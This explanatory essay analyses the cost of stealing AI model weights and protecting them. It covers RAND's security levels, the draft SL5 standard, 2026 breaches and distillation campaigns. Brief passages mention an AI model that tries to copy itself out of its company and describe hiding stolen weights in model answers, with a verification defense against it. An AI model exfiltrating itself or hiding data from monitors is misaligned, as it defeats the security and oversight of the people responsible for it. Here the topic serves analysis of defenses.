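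For a thief who cares only about money, an operation is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the value of the prize. The hackers put the C-17's development cost at $3.4 billion. If the prize is worth that much, the chance of success must exceed about 0.03 percent for a $1 million operation, 0.3 percent for a $10 million operation, and 29 percent for a $1 billion operation.

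Raising the cost of the theft from $1 million to $10 million therefore hardly changes the thief's decision. The thief would still go ahead even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. Higher costs deter this kind of thief only when they approach the value of the prize.

The example is sensitive to that value, though, and $3.4 billion is probably far too high for the files themselves. If a $1 million operation could obtain only the seven manuals that the Air Force valued at $1.53 million, it would need a 65 percent chance of success to break even. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows which figure is closer to what the files were worth to it.

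The risk of exposure adds to the expected cost. If *C* is the cost of the operation, *V* the value of the prize, *L* the loss the thief would suffer from exposure and *e* the chance of exposure, the lowest chance of success the thief would accept becomes (*C* + *eL*) / *V*. Suppose a government would pay $500 million to avoid the diplomatic trouble and expects exposure half of the time. The threshold for the $1 million operation then rises from 0.03 percent to about 7 percent. A credible threat of retaliation could in principle deter more than a great deal of extra security, but the record gives little reason to expect one. Beijing denied the thefts from American contractors, and the known penalties fell mostly on individuals.

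States also steal for reasons that can't be measured in money. The Soviet Union budgeted more for collecting Western technology than its ministries claimed to have saved, apparently because it wanted better weapons. A government that fears losing a war may spend almost any amount on theft, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

Such a government still cannot put its best people on everything, so an intelligence chief has to decide whether a hundred specialists would learn more from this target or from the next one on the list. The main sacrifice a state makes for an operation is the other operations it could have run instead.

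Brundage wants stealing AI weights to cost much more than recreating them, so that even a determined state would rather train its own model. He thinks governments have managed this with nuclear weapons, because it is cheaper and safer to build a bomb than to steal one. But a finished bomb is heavy and constantly guarded, while a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. States did steal bomb designs, which are easier to copy than bombs.

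### Why higher costs can protect a secret

Higher costs can put a target out of reach of weaker states. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on hacking, or about $400 million to $800 million a year. The estimate comes from a defector and may be too high, but even if it is accurate, one top-class operation would cost more than the country's entire annual hacking budget.

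Stronger states have to ration their cyber operations. The Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a billion-dollar operation would take more than a quarter of that. A billion dollars would also pay for a hundred standard operations. According to definitions reprinted in a later RAND report on protecting AI research methods, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A defense that stops only the standard operations therefore still protects a secret from a state that would rather use its top-priority operations on other targets.

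The prices of software flaws suggest that better defenses raise attackers' costs. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, was advertising $5 million to $7 million for a method that needs no action by the phone's owner. Apple and Google made their phones harder to attack during those years, which probably explains part of the rise. But governments and spyware companies were also buying more, and higher demand raises prices even if flaws are no harder to find. These figures are advertised offers, so actual sale prices may have been lower.

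Slowing a thief also gives the victim time to notice. Mandiant, a security company that investigates intrusions, reported that intruders in its 2011 cases had been inside for a median of 416 days before discovery, compared with 11 days in 2024. Much of the drop is due to criminals who lock computers for ransom, because they announce themselves, though victims and their suppliers have certainly improved their monitoring too. In 2024 the median was 5 days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when another outsider did.

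Detection of spies has improved much less, if at all. In September 2025 Google described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group whose intrusions had lasted 393 days on average. In 2024 American agencies said the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. RAND concludes that most state intrusions go undiscovered for years.

### Why they can fail

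A state that wants a secret badly enough will spend as much as it can to get it. The standard example is Stuxnet, which reportedly cost about $1 billion, although no government has confirmed the figure. Iran had kept the centrifuge controls at Natanz off the internet, but the attackers still reached them. The atomic bomb was also a top priority for Stalin, and no plausible increase in the cost of spying would have made him give up.

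An attacker can also switch to another route. Suppose a thief can get in through a software flaw for $2 million, by bribing an employee for $3 million or through a supplier for $4 million. If the company spends heavily until the software route costs $50 million, the thief can bribe an employee instead, so the cost of theft rises by only half, to $3 million.

In the earlier cases, attackers got around strong defenses by finding another route. Soviet intelligence bypassed the ciphers of the US embassy in Moscow by bugging its typewriters, and intruders went after Lockheed's secrets through an Australian subcontractor and through RSA. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and says that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organization from the others. The experts RAND consulted for a later study of AI research methods worried most about human sources. They also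 thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, careless settings and former employees.

Attackers can't always get around a defense by switching methods, because some protections block every route. A thief who wants a root key from a sealed hardware module needs several cardholders, however he gets into the building. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar barrier for AI models. It would physically limit how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights, so that theft would remain very slow even after other defenses had failed. A defender can therefore combine assumed breach with outright prevention, expecting intruders in most of the network but still trying to keep them from removing one large file.

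Also, nobody measures attacker cost directly. RAND scored the feasibility of each attack using interviews with experts, who disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The cases that experts can study are a biased sample, since many of them said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company can hire testers to break in and count the days they need, but testers lack a foreign state's tools and its willingness to bribe or blackmail someone.

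Market prices are a poor substitute for measuring an attacker's costs. RAND imagines an analyst who estimates that a flaw giving control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a flaw can reuse it, and over ten targets the cost would be $50,000 each. A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found that zero-days stayed undiscovered for almost seven years on average. The $400,000 for the Boeing operation may likewise be too low as a total cost but reasonable as the cost of one more theft.

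### What AI tools changed in 2025 and 2026

RAND defined its classes partly by number of people, and AI tools now do some of those people's work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it considered Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and broken into a few. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while human operators approved the main decisions. If the operators' time was the bottleneck, they could have run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff.

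This estimate is probably an upper limit. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The estimate also came from Anthropic, which sells the model, and outsiders could not verify it. Because the hackers used a commercial service, Anthropic noticed them and closed their accounts. Hackers who run a model on their own computers avoid that risk, though they may have to use a weaker one.

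Automation has helped defenders as well. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organizers had planted. The systems found 77 percent of the flaws and repaired 61 percent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. Attackers can search the same code just as cheaply, but a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone who installs the update. If this works on a large scale, attackers will have fewer zero-days to reuse, and each will cost more.

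AI also created new work for defenders. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 because false reports written with AI had swamped them. A few months earlier, a researcher using better AI tools had sent them a list of problems that led to about 50 fixes. Companies also have to protect themselves from their own AI assistants. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show an employee material from a compartment the employee isn't authorized to see. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a new kind of insider.

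It is too early to say whether attackers or defenders gained more, and the figures from 2025 describe tools that have already been replaced. The change probably matters most for how states ration their specialists' time. A leading state has always had more targets than specialists, and many secrets have been safe partly because nobody had time to steal them. If software can do most of a specialist's work, a state can pursue less important targets, and owners who relied on being a low priority will need better defenses.

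## AI model weights, 2023 to 2026: threats, defenses and known thefts

Training one of the most capable AI models takes months on thousands of processors, and the resulting weights are stored in a single large file. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs the processors, training data and methods to reproduce such a model, while a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the plan of how the model's parts connect) and computers to run the model. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

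Weights are also easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. The weights take up terabytes, and most employees can work with the model by querying it, without reading the file.

Possible thieves include competitors, criminals and foreign states. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. A company's most valuable model may be one it never sells. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft security standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose best models would be working on their successors.

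### RAND's levels and the 38 routes

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to its five classes of attacker. A system at SL1 to SL4 can probably stop attacks of the matching class, from amateur attempts to the standard operations of leading states. RAND's claim for SL5 is weaker, that such a system could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

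Some of the 38 attack routes are familiar, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password, tampering with equipment before delivery, and bribing or blackmailing an employee. Others are specific to AI, such as attacking the software that trains and runs models or reconstructing part of a model from its answers.

RAND listed a route if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in cases they could not discuss. Outsiders cannot check the last kind of evidence, but a list without it would probably leave out some of the best methods states have.

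RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked for frontier AI companies and six were government security officials. The company staff knew the defenses well, but their employers would have to pay for any improvements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, so some scores rest on few opinions.

### Where the companies stand

Anthropic has described its defenses in more detail than most companies. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place under a standard it called ASL-3. Two people had to approve access to the weights, staff computers ran only approved software, and the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not cover state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic,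 and shortly before the announcement the company also excluded sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so by its own account Anthropic was close to SL3 but did not fully meet it.

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. This is a target for future models, not a description of Google's present defenses. According to press reports in July 2025, OpenAI had tightened its security that year by adding fingerprint checks, restricting who could discuss sensitive projects and blocking unapproved outgoing connections. These measures are hard to place on RAND's scale from outside.

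The main outside judgment comes from *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that runs the task force behind the draft SL5 standard. The institute writes that current best practice at AI companies does not meet the standard, and expects that on the present course they will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The task force exists to promote SL5, but it also works with the companies' own security staff, and nobody seems to dispute that current practice falls short.

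Outside testers carried out two break-ins in 2026. In one of them, in July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started with a malicious image and spent less than $3,000 on AI tools. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

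In October a startup called Cathedral broke into Anthropic through third-party sales and personnel software. Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries and staff messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral never reached source code or weights.

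Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the American government, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

Infobae concludes that AI companies guard their models very tightly but secure their offices like any other business. The break-ins support the claim about offices better than the claim about models. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum, and neither team is known to have tried to take the weights, so the tests show little about how hard that would have been. Salaries, calendars and private messages from office systems would also help a foreign service work out which employees can reach the weights and which of them might be open to recruitment,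 much as the stolen American clearance files could.

### What SL5 would require

The draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in the spring of 2026, puts model development on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, smaller groups of machines called weight enclaves handle the weights directly and run only tested and signed software. Each enclave stays within one building, and the data line out of it is physically slow, so staff would have to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives.

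This could be a serious burden because companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centers, which requires those sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. The paper acknowledges that such training may be impossible under its rules. One workaround it mentions, and calls speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on drives once a day.

The buildings would follow some of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Computers give off faint radio signals that a listener nearby may be able to interpret, so the rooms and the racks holding the weights need shielding. Staff would enter through two sets of doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them.

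The standard sorts employees into five tiers by how close they get to the weights. People in the top tiers and their references would be interviewed, and the company would watch those employees' work closely. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on the weights, and nobody could be alone in the protected areas. But a private employer can't search government intelligence files or compel anyone to answer questions, and the standard leaves open whether private vetting is enough without government help.

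Processors are another problem, because a model's weights normally have to be decrypted while they are in use. The standard calls for chips that decrypt the weights internally and keep them hidden from the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do only part of this, since some of their protections depend on the computer's main processor. Chipmakers also do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. New protections take years to design, so AI companies would have to ask for them long before they need them.

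Even an isolated network has to take in training data, some of it from the open internet. An attacker could plant text there that changes how the model behaves, and there is reportedly no reliable way yet to detect such text.

A narrower proposal may be easier to carry out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that run finished models but never train them. They would use data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A diode on the incoming link would let questions reach the model without giving an intruder a route back out. The answers still have to leave, so RAND proposes dividing the system into separate parts and mathematically proving that the rules for passing data between them work as intended.

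RAND says companies could build these centers now with proven technology, a more optimistic view than its 2024 judgment of SL5. Most of the difference comes from the centers' smaller task. They would run fixed software, have limited connections and give few people access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also advises starting with detailed designs and prototypes, which suggests that nobody has yet tested the whole system.

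### What it would cost

The published figures cover only parts of the cost:

- **Staff.** In 2024 Anthropic's safety policy estimated that its ASL-3 standard would need 5 to 10 percent of all employees to work on security or something close to it. For a company of 4,000 people at an assumed $500,000 each, that comes to $100 million to $200 million a year.
- **Preparation.** The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The protected buildings and chips need years of notice.
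- **Switching over.** The draft standard allows six months from the decision to adopt SL5 until it is in force. The task force's website says three to six.
- **Slower computing.** Tests of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 found that encrypting data during use slowed most language-model queries by a few percent, and large models by almost nothing.

These figures can't be combined into a total. Anthropic's staffing estimate was for a standard that was not designed to stop states, so SL5 would presumably need more people, as well as new buildings. The slowdown was measured on the H100, a chip that does not meet the SL5 standard's requirements.

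The biggest drawback of working this way may be the research a company loses, and there seems to be no good estimate of that loss. Researchers would lose direct access to outside tools, wait for someone to approve their code and perhaps give up training across several sites. Nobody managed to measure how much research the Manhattan Project lost to security either.

OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a company could reach the stage the standard was written for before the buildings are ready.

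### Making the file slow to steal

Limiting the rate of outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter takes up 16 bits. Copying that file out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

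A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Engineers routinely store models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter, which reduces quality, but often only slightly.

| File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (16 bits per parameter) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 1 terabyte (8 bits) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
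| 0.5 terabytes (4 bits) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the line's full capacity and that nobody notices. A slow line helps only if someone is watching it, since state intruders have often stayed inside networks for more than 185 days. The limit also has to be physical, because an intruder who gains administrator rights can change a software setting.

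A company that sells access to its model cannot make its outbound connection very slow. Suppose a data center produces a million tokens per second for customers. A token is a piece of a word, about four characters, so the output is 4 megabytes (32 megabits) per second. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and, using all of that output, move 2 terabytes in about six days.

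In 2025 Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed a defense against thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. The company recomputes some of the answers on a trusted machine and checks whether the model could have produced them. In their tests the check slowed a thief more than 200-fold, which would turn six days into over three years. But they tested much smaller models than those at the frontier, and the method works only if the intruder has not reached the trusted machine.

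None of this stops a person from walking out with a drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold two terabytes, so the SL5 standard also requires guarded rooms with a second person present.

### The record of stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts for about 30 governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

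In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. In both cases people with permission to hold the weights seem to have passed them on, and no state is known to have been involved. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably.

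On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about their defenses and requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their model weights. He warned that one theft could instantly erase the American lead over China. Alper, who broke the story in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, noted that few cases of stolen weights were known. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy answered her immediately. If the companies answer Khanna fully, Congress may learn about failed attempts, which almost never become public.

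The nearest thing to a confirmed theft came a few weeks later, and it was carried out by criminals. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered a break-in on October 6. On October 24, the same kind of intruder reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks at first found no sign that anyone had touched customers' models. It later reported "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a few accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

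Fireworks mostly hosts models whose weights are already public, so the incomplete weights were probably from customers' adapted versions and worth far less than a frontier model's. The company believes the intruders wanted to hijack computing power and resell it, in which case they came across the weights by accident. The case is still a warning about suppliers, because the customers lost data through a cloud company that most of them had presumably never dealt with.

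The absence of a known state theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. These secrets are only a few years old, a careful thief would run the model quietly on his own computers, and a company has commercial reasons not to announce a loss.

### Other AI secrets

Thieves have certainly taken other things from AI companies. Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual who had not reached the systems where it built its models. The New York Times revealed the break-in more than a year later. No outside investigator checked whether the company was right about the hacker.

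Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages describing the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one machine. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account without setting off Google's alarms. Meanwhile he was starting an AI company in China. Google discovered the theft at the end of 2023, about a year and a half after he began. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

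Ding took designs, so a Chinese company would still have needed engineers and a chip factory to use them. The jury found that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, but it did not have to decide whether China had gained anything.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors did not explain in the complaint what he meant to do with the recordings. He has not been convicted, and nobody has publicly shown that he worked for a government. OpenAI says it has no sign that he took weights or source code.

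OpenAI says the device had been there only a few days, whereas the Soviet bugs in the Moscow embassy's typewriters stayed in place for almost eight years. Anyone who bugged a conference room would hear about research results and plans, which an enclave around the weights does not protect.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

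In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek.

These numbers suggest that the operation was cheap. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens and cost about $240,000 at $15 per million tokens, a price Anthropic has charged for a mid-range model. The text would take up about 64 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the 2-terabyte file. A limit on outgoing data could not stop such an operation, because the answers are what the company sells.

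In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning adds the agencies' authority to the claims of the models' developers, though the agencies presumably relied in part on the developers' own logs.

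China rejects such accusations. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which contain plenty of text written by other AI models. Outsiders can't easily test DeepSeek's claims or Anthropic's attribution of the accounts.

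The more important dispute is over how much the Chinese companies gained. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The two Republican chairmen were arguing for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, which gave them a reason to play down Chinese research. A distilled model usually remains weaker than the original, and its maker still needs processors, training data and good engineers. American researchers have also adopted ideas from DeepSeek's published methods.

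The same investigation found that AI capability had also moved from China to the United States. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Moonshot had published the weights, so Anysphere could obtain them without theft.

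## What the record implies for spending on AI weight security

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading AI model, so arguments about how much to spend guarding them rest largely on what happened to older secrets. People who know that history well have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### Four positions

Pessimists think a determined state will get in anyway, so heavy security mostly slows down the company that pays for it. Brundage, who calls them "security doomers" and disagrees with them, probably gives the clearest account of their case. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the owner has to protect constantly changing software, suppliers and staff. When he wrote in 2025, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If security halved the speed of a company's research, or drove its researchers to a rival, it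 could do the company more harm than theft would. American AI companies also depend on many foreign researchers, so requiring security clearances could destroy the advantage the requirement was meant to protect.

Some pessimists believe the theft has already happened. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumes that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, a remark that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Andreessen offered no evidence, and the distillation campaigns count somewhat against his claim, because companies that already had Claude's weights would have had little reason to query it through thousands of fake accounts. But Chinese intelligence may not share what it steals with private firms.

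Aschenbrenner sees the history of espionage as a reason for government-grade security. He wants isolated data centers, guarded research offices, clearances and regular penetration testing by the NSA. He reports one unnamed expert's estimate that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce its chance to below 10 percent. He answers the pessimists by arguing that a 10 percent slowdown may hurt a company acting alone, but the country is better off keeping a lead built at 90 percent speed than having a rival steal all of it.

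Aschenbrenner's main historical example is from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement, had nothing to check it against, and concluded that graphite was useless. Germany turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed its bomb program. Some historians say that another German physicist traced the error to impurities and that army officials judged pure graphite too expensive, in which case the secrecy mattered less. Germany also had no good spies in the American program, so the example shows only that withholding publication helps, not that security against spies does.

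Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Nobody has publicly shown that they did, but such a leak could stay hidden for much longer.

Brundage thinks companies can guard weights but will find it too expensive to guard most of their ideas. He would concentrate on the weights because an idea needs computers and a trained model before it is useful. He would also have governments pay for research on chips that keep weights encrypted during use, and have companies share designs for secure access. He points out that nuclear states have helped one another secure their weapons. Spreading the cost answers part of the pessimists' complaint about expense, but shared research does little about the daily inconvenience to staff.

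Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, called the problem quite solvable in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) because it requires no new fundamental science. He guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3 and that reaching SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget, but said his estimate was not well calibrated. That is several times the share of staff that Anthropic expected to need for a weaker standard. Ladish thought competition would stop companies from spending that much, and proposed a partnership with the government, in which state hackers could test the defenses better than any hired tester and officials could screen staff more thoroughly. He did not want the government to take over, because it has been hacked too and most of the best defenders work for technology companies.

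Ladish's historical evidence is uneven. He showed the F-35 beside a Chinese "copycat" fighter, but the resemblance proves little about what the thieves gained. His stronger example is the theft of American clearance files. By his account, the theft exposed even people whose records weren't taken, because the CIA kept its records in a separate database and Chinese analysts could identify some of its officers by looking for American diplomats missing from the stolen files.

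### Whether two years of protection is possible

In an online exchange, one participant defined state-proof security as protection that, over two years, would stop an attack 80 to 90 percent of the time, even if it were one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. This participant thought SL5 came close to that. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could protect a file that well while people were using it. This critic said RAND had left out standard spying techniques and that companies would refuse the isolation and supplier rules anyway. In the critic's experience, clients who asked for strong assurance would reject the only measure that provided it, adopt something weaker and pretend it was equivalent.

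Neither side offered data, and the historical cases cannot settle the question because no AI company has yet operated at SL5. But the two-year period makes the target less ambitious than it sounds. If the yearly risk of failure stayed constant, an 80 to 90 percent chance of holding for two years would mean a 33 to 59 percent chance of holding for ten. Those ten-year odds would be poor for a warhead design, which may matter for decades, but two years of protection could be enough for a model that its owner will replace within a year.

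The budget can also be justified if security falls short of 80 percent. The value of security depends on how likely theft would be without it, so security that fails half the time can be worth buying if theft would otherwise be nearly certain, and security that works 90 percent of the time may be a waste if nobody was going to steal the file. The critic's more serious objection is that companies would quietly weaken the rules, because a company could then pay most of the cost and get little of the protection.

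### Protecting ideas as well as weights

RAND extended its work on weights to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal these insights and describes five levels of protection, drawing on a workshop with 20 experts. Experts told the researchers that some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A rival can also hire the people who know the ideas. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them.

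A stolen training method may be worth more than any single set of weights because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it is useless without processors, data and good engineers. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a usable model, but could have improved each of its own.

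Compartmentalization is the main defense at every level above the lowest. At the top level, no one could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site and give up travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalization suits AI research badly, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Szilard made much the same complaint about uranium research.

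The experts largely agreed about the facts, and neither those who wanted strict measures nor those who worried about the cost denied that such measures were both necessary and costly. They disagreed about whether a particular idea was worth so much disruption, which RAND left for the companies to decide. This supports Brundage's view, but only where the strictest measures are concerned. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and Brundage also thinks some ideas are worth protecting for a while.

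### How weights differ from earlier secrets

China spent years trying to make jet engines that it could not learn to make from drawings, but a copied model works as soon as the thief installs it on suitable computers. This is a strong reason to spend more on protecting weights than the aircraft cases alone would suggest. The thief still needs some skill to run a large model efficiently and much more to improve it. East Germany gained most from theft in industries that were already close to the Western level, and the leading Chinese AI companies are close enough to use stolen weights.

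An AI model's weights are a large file that few people need to hold, so the same spending protects them more effectively than it would a secret someone can memorize. Klaus Fuchs could remember the important parts of a bomb design, but a person writing down one parameter per second would need about 32,000 years to copy a trillion of them.

**Constant use makes a commercial model easier to steal.** Brundage compares weights to root keys, but owners can keep root keys offline. A commercial model, like Microsoft's login key, has to be on running machines all day. Aschenbrenner says companies will probably have more computers running finished models than training new ones, and will guard them less. A company can avoid much of this exposure with a model it doesn't sell, but he also expects strong pressure to use the less guarded computers for automated AI research.

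**Weights lose value as newer models appear**, which is a reason to spend less on protecting any one model. RAND cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who waits 16 months needs only a quarter as much computing power to train an equivalent model. The Soviet bloc had a similar problem when it copied IBM computers that IBM was about to replace. Delaying a thief is therefore more useful for weights than for a secret that keeps its value longer.

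A model that can do AI research by itself is an important exception. Its value might not decline at all, because a thief could use it to build its successors. Aschenbrenner fears the theft of such a model most, because it could let a rival far behind catch up quickly. Much of his disagreement with the pessimists therefore depends on whether such models arrive soon.

Rivals have substitutes for stolen weights. They can distill a model through its public service or start from published weights, so a theft adds less to what they already have. The Soviet bloc had fewer alternatives under the embargo. Brundage replies that distilled models still lag behind the originals. That is probably right for the best models, and weight security protects the original's lead over the best substitute.

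**Running the model takes scarce chips.** A thief with few chips can serve only a few users or run a few automated researchers. The Soviet Union had a bomb design in 1945 but had to wait for plutonium, and a chip shortage could similarly limit the gain from stolen weights. The shortage lowers the commercial loss more than the loss from misuse, because a small group planning an attack may need to run only one copy of the model.

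### What the defender gets for the money

As an example with invented figures, suppose that strict security costs $1 billion over two years and that a theft would cost the owner and its country $10 billion. The security pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points, because 10 percent of $10 billion is $1 billion.

If rivals could get 70 percent of the benefit by distillation or from open models, preventing the theft would save only the remaining $3 billion. The security would then have to lower the chance of theft by more than 33 percentage points to be worth its cost. The table shows other cases.

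| Invented case | Cost of security | Loss that security could prevent | Cut in the chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 points |
| Rivals get 70 percent by other routes | $1 billion | $3 billion | 33 points |
| The same, plus $1 billion of lost research | $2 billion | $3 billion | 67 points |
| Security takes a third of a $15 billion budget | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50 points |
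| The model can do AI research by itself | $5 billion | $100 billion | 5 points |

Extra security cannot lower the chance of theft below zero, so in the third case it could be worth its cost only if theft were at least 67 percent likely without it. In the last case, it could be worth its cost even if the company were already fairly safe.

Security that only delays a theft can also be worth its cost. If the $10 billion loss halves every eight months, delaying the theft by 16 months reduces the loss to $2.5 billion, a saving of $7.5 billion. A 14 percent chance of that saving is worth about $1.05 billion, so spending $1 billion on it would be reasonable.

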